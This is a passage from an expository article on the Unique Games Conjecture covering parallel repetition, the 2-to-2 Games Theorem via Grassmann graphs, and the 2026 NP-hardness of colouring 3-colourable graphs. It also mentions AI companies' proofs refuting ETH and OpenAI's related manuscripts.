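Both companies formalized their results in Lean. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the formal statement of OpenAI's result and found that it correctly expresses a somewhat weaker bound, which is still subexponential and so refutes ETH. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported on 28 November that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had posted a third, simpler proof, which is elementary, self-contained and 18 pages long.

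The algorithms have no practical use. Szeider calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm achieving the bound above does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the same general design can gain anything on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

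The refutation removes the assumption behind the table but barely affects the argument about unique games. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt stated in 1990. They show it is equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−c)) for any constant c > 0. The new algorithms don't violate it, since n log log n / √(log n) eventually exceeds n^(1−c) for every such c.

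Brunner and colleagues prove that, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, if a reduction from 3-SAT produces instances of size nᵇ, no algorithm can solve the target problem in time exponential in any power of the instance size below 1/b. They do not discuss unique games, but their theorem applies directly to such games. The subexponential algorithm for unique games takes time exponential in the instance size raised to the power 100ε, so 100ε must be at least 1/b, which is the condition in the table. Even if the hypothesis failed and 3-SAT took only time 2^√n, the exponents in the table would halve but still grow without limit. The argument would fail only if 3-SAT could be solved in time 2^(nᶜ) for every c > 0.

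### What the proof left standing

The guarantees of all these algorithms are unconditional, so neither the proof of the conjecture nor the refutation of ETH changes them. But unless P equals NP, the proof rules out extending these algorithms to a polynomial-time algorithm for all unique games. Khot, Kindler and colleagues showed in 2005 that if the conjecture is true, the guarantee of roughly k^(−ε/2) is essentially optimal. Charikar, Makarychev and Makarychev's rounding is therefore close to the best that a fast algorithm can do on general games with many labels.

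The algorithms for special graphs now limit where hard games can occur. Unless P equals NP, a reduction from 3-SAT cannot produce only games on expanders, or only games on graphs where low-degree sum-of-squares proofs show that small sets expand well. Sum-of-squares programs of any fixed degree must also fail on some games. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the degree they need grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of vertices, because programs of smaller degree would solve 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allows.

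The subexponential algorithm still runs in the time that Arora and colleagues proved. They had asked whether someone could reduce that time from exponential in n^(O(ε)) to exponential in n^(o(1)), where the exponent of n shrinks to 0 as the game grows. For small enough constants ε and δ, the conjecture and the Satisfiability Hypothesis together rule this out. Unique games with very small ε then take more than polynomial time but much less than 3-SAT, which is the middle ground that made the doubters suspicious.

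## Why was it hard to prove, and how far had people got by 2018?

Long before 2018, researchers could produce NP-hard games with many-to-one rules and an enormous gap, and NP-hard unique games with a very small gap. Proving the conjecture required one-to-one rules and an enormous gap in the same game.

### Turning many-to-one rules into one-to-one rules

The standard route from the PCP theorem, through parallel repetition, gives d-to-1 games with a very large d. An easy way to make such a game unique is to give every right label d copies, so that each group of d left labels corresponds to a group of d right labels, and then replace each constraint with d new ones. Each new constraint pairs off the labels in the two groups, and every possible pair occurs in exactly one of the new constraints. A labelling therefore satisfies exactly one of the new constraints if it satisfied the old one, and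 none otherwise, which divides the value of the game by d.

In the earlier example with 44 repetitions, d was about 3 × 10²⁶. Splitting the constraints therefore lowers the value from 1 to about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ in the good case and from 0.01 to about 3 × 10⁻²⁹ in the bad case. The ratio stays the same, but the conjecture requires a value near 1 in the good case. Fewer repetitions keep d small but leave a much smaller gap. With a single round, d is 4. If the bad-case value is 0.9 before the constraints are split, the values afterwards are 0.25 in the good case and 0.225 in the bad case.

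### Widening a small gap

Another plan was to repeat games that are already unique. If the rule in every round is a permutation, the combined rule for lists of answers is also a permutation, so the repeated game is still unique. The natural starting point was Max-Cut, where the conjecture implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish a value of 1 − ε² from a value of 1 − (2/π)ε.

For ε = 0.001, these values are 0.999999 and about 0.99936. If the value of a repeated game were the product of the values of its rounds, the two values after 10,000 rounds would be 0.99 and 0.0017, which is the kind of gap the conjecture needs.

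Nobody could prove the initial gap. Håstad, Huang and colleagues (2017) studied linear equations modulo 2 with two variables each. They showed that when a fraction ε of the equations must fail, it is NP-hard to find a solution in which fewer than about 1.375ε fail. The previous best factor, 1.25, was over 15 years old. In the example above, the fraction that fails has to grow by a factor of about 640.

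The known theorems about repetition were also too weak. Anup Rao proved in *Parallel Repetition in Projection Games and a Concentration Bound* that n rounds of a unique game of value 1 − η have value at most (1 − η²)^(Ω(n)), where Ω hides a constant factor. If that constant is 1, the bound for η = 0.00064 after 10,000 rounds is 0.996, which is above the value in the good case. Researchers hoped to replace η² with η. This stronger bound, known as strong parallel repetition, would have made the conjecture equivalent to the hardness of the Max-Cut gap problem.

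### Raz's counterexample

*A Counterexample to Strong Parallel Repetition* (Raz, 2008) disproved it with a simple game. The referee picks a random vertex on a cycle of m vertices, where m is odd, and asks one player for its colour, 0 or 1. Half the time, the other player gets the same vertex and has to give the same answer. Otherwise, the other player gets a neighbouring vertex and has to give the opposite answer. Two colours aren't enough to make every pair of neighbours on an odd cycle differ, but the players can agree to alternate colours everywhere except across one edge. They lose only if the referee picks that edge, so the value is 1 − 1/(2m).

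If the players treat n rounds separately, they win with probability about 1 − n/(2m) when n is much smaller than m. They do better by choosing the bad edges after they get the questions. In each round, each player draws a bad edge at random, favoring edges on the far side of the cycle heavily over edges near their own vertex. If both players draw the same bad edge in every round, and none of these edges touches a vertex they were asked about, they win the whole game.

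The two vertices in each round are at most one step apart, so the players draw from nearly the same distribution. Using a list of random numbers agreed in advance, they can make the same draw with high probability. The chance that their choices differ anywhere grows like √n/m instead of n/m, for the same reason that it takes about 10,000 tosses, rather than 100, to notice a 1 percent bias in a coin. On a cycle of 10,001 vertices, players who treat 10,000 rounds separately lose about 39 percent of the time. With Raz's strategy they lose about 1 percent of the time, up to a constant factor.

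*Rounding Parallel Repetitions of Unique Games*, by Barak, Hardt and colleagues, showed that the games needed for a hardness proof are the ones that fail, so odd cycles are not an exception. If the semidefinite relaxation of a two-label game has optimum 1 − δ, the players can win all ℓ rounds with probability at least 1 − 4√(ℓδ). A similar bound holds for larger alphabets. Over many rounds, the value of the repeated game is determined by the relaxation's optimum rather than the original game's value, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

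A hardness proof needs bad instances that a semidefinite program cannot distinguish from good ones. In the example, these are games with a value of 0.99936 whose relaxation has an optimum of about 0.999999. After 10,000 rounds, such a game still has a value of at least 0.6, instead of the hoped-for 0.0017.

Repetition was still useful when the initial gap was wider. Rao's bound implies that the conjecture is true if and only if, for some function f that grows without limit, it is hard to distinguish games of value 1 − ε² from games of value 1 − ε·f(1/ε). The Goemans–Williamson algorithm solves this problem for games with two labels, so the starting games need more than two. *Strong Parallel Repetition for Unique Games on Small Set Expanders* (Moshkovitz, 2021) later avoided the obstacle for games on graphs where small sets expand well, by enlarging the set of labels before repeating.

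### Two requirements for the encoding

One can also try to design a reduction that produces one-to-one constraints directly through the tables that encode the labels. As explained earlier, the two-bit test with the long code fails on Label Cover because the set F′ reveals which edge the verifier is testing. For a clause with three variables, the long code has 2⁷ = 128 entries, and only eight of them are for sets that can occur as F′. After two repetitions, the table has 2⁴⁹ entries, about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, of which at most 144 can occur. Even if all of those are correct, the other entries could be anything.

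Braverman, Khot and Minzer describe the missing property as sub-code covering in *On Rich 2-to-1 Games*. The entries that correspond to a random neighbour's table must be spread almost evenly over the vertex's whole table. The Hadamard code, which records the parity of every subset of a label's bits, is much shorter and can have this property. But its usual test reads three bits, so the test doesn't give two-variable constraints.

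Khot and Moshkovitz (2014), in *Candidate Lasserre Integrality Gap For Unique Games*, proposed a code with both a unique test and sub-code covering. Each label is a vector a of real numbers, encoded as a table with a sign for every point x. The sign flips whenever the inner product a·x passes an integer. A small change to x rarely changes the sign, so one can test a table by checking that its entries at two nearby points are equal, which is a unique constraint. They applied the code to linear equations over the real numbers and suggested that even large sum-of-squares programs might fail on the resulting games.

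They couldn't prove that their bad instances had low value. In *Reduction From Non-Unique Games To Boolean Unique Games*, Eldan and Moshkovitz explain the difficulty for a simpler code, which records only whether a·x is positive. If correct tables pass the test with probability 1 − δ, a proof has to deal with all tables that pass with probability 1 − Cδ, for a large constant C. These include tables that combine several different vectors and some that resemble no correct table.

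The candidate reduction was also exponentially large, and its target was a gap between 1 − δ and 1 − Cδ for games with two labels. Without strong parallel repetition, nobody knew how to derive the full conjecture from the hardness of that gap. Eldan and Moshkovitz later gave an efficient reduction with a proof of soundness, but it starts from a geometric problem whose NP-hardness they could only conjecture.

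### The 2-to-2 Games Theorem

The largest advance before 2026 was a theorem about games that are almost unique. In a 2-to-2 game, each constraint divides the labels at both ends of the edge into pairs, and matches each pair at one end with a pair at the other. Either label of a pair fits either label of the matching pair. The theorem says:

> For every ε > 0, there is an alphabet size for which it is NP-hard to tell 2-to-2 games of value at least 1 − ε from those of value at most ε.

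The proof took five papers. *On Independent Sets, 2-to-2 Games and Grassmann Graphs*, which Khot, Minzer and Safra first posted in 2016, gave a reduction that would yield the √2 bound for Vertex Cover if a combinatorial hypothesis held. In *Towards a Proof of the 2-to-1 Games Conjecture*, Dinur, Khot and three colleagues modified the reduction so that a related hypothesis would imply the theorem itself. They proved part of what they needed in *On non-optimally expanding sets in Grassmann graphs*. Barak, Kothari and Steurer (2018) showed in *Small-Set Expansion in Shortcode Graph and the 2-to-2 Conjecture* that the rest would follow from a statement about which sets of vertices expand poorly. Khot, Minzer and Safra proved that statement in January 2018 in *Pseudorandom Sets in Grassmann Graph have Near-Perfect Expansion*.

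### The Grassmann graph

The reduction starts from Håstad's linear equations modulo 2 with three variables each. An assignment to the n variables defines a linear function f on n-bit strings, where f(x) is the sum modulo 2 of the values of the variables that x selects. Each equation then fixes one value of f. For example, "the first three variables add up to 1" means that f(1, 1, 1, 0, …, 0) = 1.

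A subspace is a non-empty set of strings that contains the sum of any two of its members, where addition is bit by bit modulo 2. A subspace of dimension ℓ has 2^ℓ members. The Grassmann graph has a vertex for every ℓ-dimensional subspace and joins two of them if they share exactly half of their members. To encode f, we label each subspace L with the values of f on L. Each L has 2^ℓ possible labels, one for each linear function on L.

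Suppose n = 3, ℓ = 2, and f adds the first two bits. The subspace L = {000, 100, 010, 110} gets the values 0, 1, 1, 0, and L′ = {000, 100, 001, 101} gets the values 0, 1, 0, 1. Their labels agree on the strings they share, 000 and 100. If we know only the label of L, the label of L′ must be 1 at 100 but could be 0 or 1 at 001, and its value at 101 then follows by addition. Two labels of L′ therefore fit the label of L, and the same holds in the other direction, so the constraint is 2-to-2.

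The consistency test picks a random edge of the graph and accepts if the two labels agree on the shared strings, as they always do in a correct encoding.

### Why agreement can be local

A reduction also needs some form of converse, but the simplest one is false. A labelling can pass the test with constant probability even if no single linear function gives a constant fraction of its labels, as a counterexample by Khot, Minzer and Safra shows. In a simplified version, fix a subspace Z of dimension n − ℓ and choose a random linear function f_z for every non-zero string z in Z. When ℓ is large and n is much larger, about 58 percent of the vertices L contain exactly one non-zero string z from Z. Label each of these with the values of f_z, and label the others arbitrarily.

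A random neighbour of L contains z about half the time, and in three quarters of those cases z is the only non-zero string from Z in that neighbour. The labels of L and the neighbour then both come from f_z, so the test accepts on at least a fifth of the edges. But any single linear function matches only a tiny fraction of the labels, because the functions f_z are unrelated.

The labelling is still consistent in places. Among the vertices that contain one particular z from Z, more than half carry the values of f_z. Khot, Minzer and Safra call restricting attention to such vertices "zooming in". One can also zoom out, by looking only at vertices contained in a given large subspace W. Dinur, Khot and colleagues hypothesised that zooming in and out is enough to find consistency in any labelling that passes the test with probability at least δ. That is, there are subspaces Q and W and a linear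 function that matches a constant fraction of the labels on the vertices that contain Q and lie in W. The dimension of Q, the number of dimensions that W lacks, and the constant fraction depend only on δ.

### Sets that expand poorly

Barak, Kothari and Steurer turned this into a question about the graph alone. They worked with a closely related graph whose vertices are ℓ × n matrices of bits. Two matrices share an edge if they differ by a matrix of the form abᵀ, whose rows are all either b or zero. The encoding of an assignment s labels each matrix M with the product Ms. Moving from M to M + abᵀ adds a to this label if the inner product of b and s is 1, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This gives the same kind of 2-to-2 test.

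They first add a random linear function to the given labelling. On average, this makes the two labels equal on at least half of the edges that passed the test. They then group the vertices by label. If the two ends of a random edge have equal labels with probability η, then for some label, a random step from its group stays inside the group with probability at least η, so that group has expansion at most 1 − η. If every set with expansion this low fills a constant fraction of some zoomed part of the graph, most of the proof is complete, because a constant label on that part corresponds to a linear function.

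A random small set has expansion close to 1, since almost every step leaves it. A zoomed set, such as the subspaces that contain a given string z, also makes up a vanishing fraction of the Grassmann graph, but a random neighbour of one of these subspaces still contains z about half the time.

Eigenvalues show why poor expansion requires this kind of structure. After scaling, the distinct eigenvalues of the Grassmann graph are about 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The function that is 1 on a set S and 0 elsewhere splits into one component for each eigenvalue. The probability that a random step from S stays in S is the average of the eigenvalues, weighted by each component's share of the function's squared length. The share for eigenvalue 1 equals the density of S, which is negligible if S is small. If the expansion of S is below 3/4, a step stays inside with probability above 1/4, so the component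 for eigenvalue 1/2 must have a noticeable share. More generally, for any fixed expansion below 1, some component near the top of the list must have a constant share.

The component for 1/2 adds up a contribution from each string in L, and that contribution depends on how dense S is among the subspaces that contain the string. The next component does the same for two-dimensional subspaces of L, and so on.

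Suppose S has density μ and is not unusually dense in any zoomed part. The components near the top then satisfy an inequality like the hypercontractive one described earlier, so they are rarely much larger than their typical size. But a component with a constant share must have a constant average over S, which makes up a fraction μ of the vertices. The inequality allows values that large on only about a fraction μ² of the vertices. This is impossible for small μ, so S must be dense in some zoomed part.

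*On non-optimally expanding sets in Grassmann graphs* proved this for sets with expansion below 3/4. In 2018, Khot, Minzer and Safra extended the result to all eigenvalues and showed that a set with negligible density in every zoomed part has expansion 1 − o(1). Their paper later appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics*.

### From the test to a reduction

The test checks a single encoding, but the reduction also has to connect the encodings to the equations. To do this, it uses a game in which the referee picks k random equations and asks one player for the values of all their variables. The referee asks the other player about the same variables, except that for each equation, two of the three are left out with probability k^(−3/4).

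If k is 100 million, the second player is missing only about 200 variables out of 300 million. But that still leaves about 100 of the second player's equations incomplete. If no assignment comes close to satisfying all the equations, the players' chance of winning falls exponentially with the number of incomplete equations.

Each set of k equations gets its own copy of the Grassmann graph, and further constraints join copies that share almost all their variables. Because the second player's set is nearly complete, the subspaces that use only its variables are close to a fair sample of all subspaces in the copy, which is called the sub-code covering property. The Grassmann encoding can have this property because its length is a fixed power of the number of labels, while the long code's length is exponential in that number.

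If the resulting 2-to-2 game had a labelling of noticeable value, the players could use it to win the original game too often. Each player would look for a linear function that matches the labels in their copy and answer with the corresponding assignment. This works only if both players focus on the same subspace Q, but they can't communicate to agree on one. Khot, Minzer and Safra therefore have the referee send both players a random Q as advice, and show that this barely helps players who cheat.

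The completeness is 1 − ε instead of 1 because the constraints are linear. If they could all hold at once, Gaussian elimination would find a solution, as Bafna, Chou and Song (2018) point out in *An Exposition of Dinur-Khot-Kindler-Minzer-Safra's Proof*.

### Halfway to the conjecture

The theorem directly implies that for every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to tell unique games of value at least 1/2 − ε from unique games of value at most ε. The proof replaces each 2-to-2 constraint with two unique constraints. Wherever the original constraint matches the pair a, a′ with the pair b, b′, one new constraint pairs a with b and a′ with b′, and the other pairs a with b′ and a′ with b. As in the construction for d-to-1 games, this divides the value by d, but d is now only 2.

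Boaz Barak called this result "halfway" in a technical sense in *Unique Games Conjecture* (2018), a Windows on Theory blog post from the day the last paper appeared. The soundness is as low as the conjecture requires, but the completeness is 1/2 instead of nearly 1. The other half did not follow from this result, and there is no general way to raise the value in the good case while keeping it low in the bad case.

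The result mattered more to the debate about the conjecture than one would guess from the number 1/2. Earlier NP-hardness results for unique games covered only cases where completeness and soundness were so close that the problem seemed to need fully exponential time. The new result covers games that the subexponential algorithm of Arora, Barak and Steurer can handle. Doubters had also found it suspicious that a proof would need a reduction whose size grows as a very large power of the input's length, but the 2-to-2 theorem has such a reduction. According to Eldan and Moshkovitz, for completeness 1 − δ it turns an input of size n into a game of size n^(c(δ)), where c(δ) is at least 1/δ.

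Barak, one of the inventors of the subexponential algorithm, wrote that he had believed the conjecture was false until this series of papers, and that it was now most likely true. The complexity theorist Oded Goldreich found it most fascinating that unique games with values such as 0.4999 and 0.001 have intermediate hardness. In his view, this cast concrete doubt on the claim that the known algorithms were evidence against the conjecture. Braverman, Khot and Minzer wrote in 2019 that most researchers had been sceptical before the theorem. The change of opinion was reasonable because the main argument against the conjecture applied equally to a statement that had turned out to be true.

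According to the conference version of *Towards a Proof of the 2-to-1 Games Conjecture*, the theorem also implies that it is NP-hard to colour an almost 4-colourable graph with any constant number of colours.

### Why the method stopped at one half

Near completeness 1, the theorem improved the known results only by a constant factor. Suppose 2 percent of a game's constraints come from a hard game of value 1/2 or almost 0, and the other 98 percent are trivial to satisfy. The whole game then has value 0.99 or about 0.98, so the violated fraction doubles from 1 percent to about 2 percent. This beats the earlier factor of 1.375, but the conjecture requires an increase from 1 percent to nearly 100 percent.

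The loss of one half comes from the code. In the matrix version, a step changes the label by either 0 or a, and a unique test can accept only one of these. If it accepts only when the labels are equal, a correct encoding passes half the time. Barak, Kothari and Steurer suggested replacing matrices with three-dimensional arrays of bits. The label then changes only if two independent random bits are both 1, so a correct encoding passes with probability 3/4. A fourth dimension would raise this to 7/8, and each further dimension would bring it closer to 1.

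They couldn't fit this code into the reduction because it is too long for the number of assignments it encodes. With matrices, there are 2ⁿ correct encodings and 2^(ℓn) positions in each, so the length is a fixed power of the number of encodings. With ℓ × n × n arrays, there are at most 2^(2n) correct encodings and 2^(ℓn²) positions in each. For ℓ = 3 and n = 100, the number of positions rises from 2³⁰⁰ to 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰. The longer the code is, the more alike the two players' sets must be for the covering argument to work, but if the sets are too alike, the referee can't catch players who cheat.

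Braverman and colleagues also thought that a straightforward extension was unlikely to work, since the Hadamard and Grassmann codes require every rule and every test to be linear. They proposed using games they call rich instead. A 2-to-1 rule divides the left labels into pairs, and a game is rich if, at every left vertex, a random edge is equally likely to give any possible pairing. The games from the 2-to-2 proof have only linear pairings, in which adding a fixed string b to any label gives its partner. With eight labels, 7 of the 105 possible pairings are linear.

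They proved that the Unique Games Conjecture is equivalent to the statement that rich 2-to-1 games are NP-hard with completeness just below 1, and suggested enlarging the set of pairings step by step until it contained all of them. Nobody completed that programme before 2026. Because the two statements are equivalent, the proof of the conjecture also proves that rich games are hard.

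## What was proved in 2026 about d-to-1 games and graph coloring?

The 2-to-2 theorem of 2018 and the Unique Games Conjecture both allow a few violated constraints in the good case, but graph colouring allows none. A graph is 3-colourable if each vertex can be given one of three colours so that the two ends of every edge differ. In a manuscript first posted in September 2026, Yumou Fei, Dor Minzer and Shuo Wang of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology prove that, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can colour every 3-colourable graph with a constant number of colours. They derive this from a theorem about 4-to-1 games with perfect completeness.

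### Why a few violated constraints are too many

A reduction from unique games of value 0.99 usually carries the 1 percent of violated constraints over into its output. This matters little for Max-Cut, where it only makes the largest cut slightly smaller. In a colouring problem, one small part that can't be coloured breaks the promise that the whole graph can be. For example, a graph with four vertices all joined to one another has no 3-colouring, even if its other million vertices are easy to colour.

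Reductions from the Unique Games Conjecture therefore give hardness results only for graphs that are almost colourable. In *NP-Hardness of Almost Coloring Almost 3-Colorable Graphs*, Hecht, Minzer and Safra (2023) proved such a result without assuming any conjecture. In their yes-instances, three colours are enough for all but a small fraction of the vertices.

Hardness for almost colourable graphs doesn't imply hardness for colourable ones. Linear equations modulo 2 and unique games are both hard when nearly all constraints can be satisfied together, but easy when all of them can. The same might have been true of colouring.

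### From four colours to five

In 1983 Avi Wigderson found a simple algorithm for colouring 3-colourable graphs. In a valid 3-colouring, no neighbour of a vertex has that vertex's colour, so two colours are enough for the neighbours, and a 2-colouring is easy to find by propagation. On a graph with n vertices, the algorithm finds a vertex with at least √n uncoloured neighbours and colours those neighbours with two new colours. It repeats this step, at most √n times, until no such vertex is left. Every remaining vertex then has fewer than √n uncoloured neighbours, so another √n colours are enough for the rest. The total is about 3√n, or 3,000 colours for a million vertices. Later algorithms reduced the number to slightly less than n^0.2, which still grows with n but is only about 16 for a million vertices if one ignores constant factors.

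NP-hardness results covered only a few colours beyond three. Sanjeev Khanna, Nathan Linial and Shmuel Safra proved that it is NP-hard to colour a 3-colourable graph with four colours. Nearly two decades later, Jakub Bulín, Andrei Krokhin and Jakub Opršal extended this to five colours by studying the functions that combine several 3-colourings of the same graph into one 5-colouring. They later published the result in a longer paper with Libor Barto. Nobody could rule out a fast algorithm that colours every 3-colourable graph with six colours.

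Khot's d-to-1 conjectures were known to imply much stronger results. Irit Dinur, Elchanan Mossel and Oded Regev showed that if the 2-to-1 conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to colour a 4-colourable graph with any constant number of colours. Guruswami and Sandeep (2020), in *d-to-1 Hardness of Coloring 4-colorable Graphs with O(1) colors*, reached the same conclusion from the weaker assumption that the d-to-1 conjecture holds for at least one value of d, however large. Both results require perfect completeness, which the 2018 theorem does not have.

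| Result | Promise about the graph | Number of colours that is still hard | Assumption besides P ≠ NP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna, Linial and Safra | 3-colourable | 4 | none |
| Dinur, Mossel and Regev | 4-colourable | any constant | 2-to-1 conjecture |
| Barto, Bulín, Krokhin and Opršal | 3-colourable | 5 | none |
| Guruswami and Sandeep | 4-colourable | any constant | d-to-1 conjecture for some d |
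| Hecht and colleagues | almost 3-colourable | any constant | none |
| Fei and colleagues | 3-colourable | any constant | none |

### From a 4-to-1 game to a graph

Fei and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that it is NP-hard to distinguish 4-to-1 games of value 1 from those of value close to 0. This is the d-to-1 conjecture for d = 4, and the colouring result follows from it by known methods.

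Suppose two left vertices v and v′ of the game share a right neighbour w. Each label of w fits four labels of v and four labels of v′, so the labels of v and v′ fall into matching groups of four. The reduction replaces each left vertex with a cloud of new vertices, one for every way of assigning one of eight colours to each of its labels. It joins a vertex in v's cloud to a vertex in the cloud of v′ if no group of v's labels shares a colour with its matching group. Eight colours are enough for such edges to exist because the four labels in one group use at most four colours, which leaves at least four for the matching group.

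If a labelling satisfies every constraint in the game, each new vertex can take the colour written next to the correct label. The labels of v and v′ both fit the label of w, so they lie in matching groups, and the two ends of the edge get different colours. The graph is therefore 8-colourable. If the labelling violated even one constraint, some edges could have the same colour at both ends.

For the converse, suppose the graph can be coloured with k colours. Some colour covers at least 1/k of the vertices, and those vertices form an independent set. As in Khot and Regev's proof for Vertex Cover, a large independent set leads to short lists of labels for many vertices of the game. Choosing labels from these lists satisfies more constraints than is possible in a game of very low value. So if the game's value is low enough, no independent set contains a small fraction δ or more of the graph's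 vertices.

In a 2-to-1 game, each group contains only two labels and four colours are enough, which is why Dinur, Mossel and Regev obtained 4-colourable graphs.

### From eight colours to three

A second construction, the arc graph, lowers the number of colours. Krokhin, Opršal, Marcin Wrochna and Stanislav Živný had used it to compare colouring problems. The arc graph of a graph G has two vertices for each edge of G, one for each direction, and joins the arc u→v to every arc v→w.

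If G has an 8-colouring, its arc graph has a 5-colouring. Five symbols form ten pairs, so each of the eight colours can be assigned a different pair. The arc u→v gets a symbol that is in the pair of u but not in the pair of v. The arc v→w gets a symbol from the pair of v, so neighbouring arcs always get different symbols. Four symbols form six pairs, enough for five colours, so repeating the construction gives a 4-colourable graph.

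The step from four colours to three uses a new graph whose vertices are the two-edge walks u→v→w in the original graph, with each one joined to every walk v→w→x. If v has colour 1, 2 or 3, the walk takes the colour of v. If v has colour 4, then u and w have other colours, and the walk takes a colour from 1, 2 and 3 that neither u nor w has. Its neighbours have u or w in the middle and take the colour of that vertex, so this is a proper 3-colouring.

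The argument also needs a way to turn a colouring of the arc graph into a colouring of the original graph G. Given a colouring of the arc graph with k colours, each vertex v of G gets as its label the set of colours on the arcs that leave v. For an edge from u to v, the colour of the arc u→v belongs to the set of u but cannot belong to the set of v. The sets therefore differ, and G has a colouring with at most 2ᵏ colours. The reduction from eight colours to three applies this construction four times, since two-edge walks count as two applications. If some algorithm could colour the final graph with four colours, the original graph would have a colouring with 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ colours. This number is huge but constant, and the 4-to-1 theorem rules out every constant number of colours.

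Under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, Fei and colleagues also rule out algorithms that use more colours as the graph gets larger. However, their result only covers the case where the number of colours grows like a logarithm of a logarithm and so on, probably with at most ten logarithms.

The theorem has consequences beyond graphs. Suppose the objects in a list of triples can be coloured red and blue so that no triple has only one colour. Then the objects of one colour make up at least half of the total and contain no complete triple. Yet for any δ > 0, it is NP-hard to find a set that contains a fraction δ of the objects and no complete triple. It is also NP-hard to fill in the missing entries of a matrix so that all entries are bounded and the rank is at most k, for any constant k above 3. This holds even if at least 90 percent of the entries are known and some completion with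 bounded entries has rank at most 3.

### Replacing linear equations with quadratic ones

The 2018 proof starts from linear equations modulo 2, so it cannot have perfect completeness. Fei and colleagues start from quadratic equations instead. For example, three bits x, y and z are not all equal exactly when

x + y + z + xy + yz + zx = 1 modulo 2.

Gaussian elimination doesn't solve such systems in general. It is NP-hard to tell systems in which all the equations can hold at once from systems in which a constant fraction must fail.

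The Grassmann code from the 2018 proof can check only linear equations. A possible workaround is to treat each product of two variables as a new variable. An assignment x then becomes a square table with the entry xᵢxⱼ in row i and column j, and each quadratic equation becomes linear in the entries. But this creates two new problems.

First, the players could use a table that doesn't come from any assignment, since Gaussian elimination easily finds tables that satisfy the linear equations. In a correct table, every row is either x or zero, so the table has rank at most 1. The referee therefore picks a small random subspace U and checks that the table restricted to U has rank at most 1.

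This extra check is why the number is 4. In the Grassmann test, one player's subspace has one more dimension than the other's, which leaves two possible answers for the larger subspace. The rank check uses a second pair of subspaces of the same kind and leaves another two possibilities, so there are at most four in total.

Passing the rank check shows only that a table has low rank, so it could be a sum of several correct tables. Fei and colleagues prove that the starting problem remains hard even if the players may use sums of a bounded number of correct tables.

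### Hiding the missing variables

The second problem concerns the covering property described in the previous section. In the example with 100 million equations, one player gets the values of all 300 million variables, and the other is missing about 200 of them. In the linear version, the first player sees strings with zeros in those 200 positions. The player can't tell which variables are missing, because about half of those 200 bits would have been zero anyway, and the number of zeros in such a string varies by thousands by chance.

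In the quadratic version, each missing variable makes a whole row and a whole column of the table zero. A random table of this size almost never has an all-zero row, so the first player would immediately see which variables the other player is missing.

Fei and colleagues first tried keeping only some of the products, chosen according to a sparse graph. This restored the covering property, but a rank check then constrained only a small part of the table, so the players could prepare a table that was correct near the check and arbitrary elsewhere.

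The successful solution starts by moving the rank check into a separate layer between the equation game and the encoding. In that layer, the subspace U consists of strings rather than tables, so the 200 missing variables stay hidden. The first player knows U and could prepare a different table for each U. But the second player doesn't know exactly which U the first player got, and the two players' tables have to agree, so the first player's tables for different U must often agree with one another. The 2018 theorem on Grassmann graphs then implies that, after zooming in, many of them come from a single table.

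Next, the referee hides the real question among t questions, where t is very large. Both players get the same question in every position except one. Fei and colleagues call this lazy parallel repetition. Both players still have to answer the real question, so the repetition doesn't make cheating easier, but the first player can no longer tell where it is.

Coin tosses show why this works. Suppose someone tosses 10,000 coins and then turns a random one to heads. This adds half a head on average, while the number of heads typically varies by about 50 by chance, so an observer who sees all the coins can hardly tell whether anyone has interfered. Tables with empty rows are much rarer than heads, so t has to be large enough that some of the other tables have empty rows by chance. The required t is enormous, but it doesn't depend on the size of the input.

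### The new code

One difficulty remained with the random subspace that the referee sends both players as advice. Describing a random table takes a number of bits proportional to the square of the number of variables, but the advice for the real question contains only a number proportional to the number of variables.

Fei and colleagues therefore use a sparser code for that question, based on a construction that Louis Golowich published in 2023. It uses only subspaces whose members all have low rank, because a table of low rank takes far fewer bits to describe. For example, three tables A, B and C of rank 1 give the subspace {0, A + B, A + C, B + C}, in which no table has rank above 2. The other t − 1 questions keep the ordinary Grassmann code, and the paper's new code combines the two. Its analysis is harder than in 2018, because the known theorem covers the ordinary Grassmann graph and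 the second player's subspaces form a different graph. To handle this, Fei and colleagues combine linear functions from many of the second player's questions into one function for the first player, where the theorem applies.

They write that the mathematical ideas and the overall approach are their own, and that they used versions of ChatGPT for polishing and proofreading.

### Publishing ahead of OpenAI

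On the morning of 11 September 2026, a friend texted Minzer to ask whether he was close to settling a famous open question. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that he first took it for a joke. More messages followed, with a rumour that OpenAI had a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and might publish it any day, and a suggestion that he release any results of his own now.

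According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), the three researchers set out in 2025 to prove the 2-to-1 conjecture with perfect completeness. In April 2026 they found a way to make their new code work with the rest of the argument, but for 4-to-1 games. They were still writing the paper when the rumour reached them.

On 14 September, Fei and colleagues posted the paper to the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, a website where complexity theorists share new work. This version had 95 pages. According to Huxiu, the authors explained in a note on the first page that the mathematics was complete but the presentation was not yet what they wanted. Some sections consisted almost entirely of definitions, theorems and proofs. A revised version followed on 8 October.

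The Unique Games Conjecture does not imply their theorem, so the rumoured proof alone would not have made it redundant. A proof of the 2-to-1 conjecture would make it redundant, and OpenAI's release also contained a manuscript on that conjecture.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

OpenAI published its results on 6 October, 22 days after the first version of the paper by Fei and colleagues. The *OpenAI Math Collection* has separate entries for the Unique Games Conjecture, "Perfect completeness for 2-to-1 games" and "Hardness of coloring three-colorable graphs".

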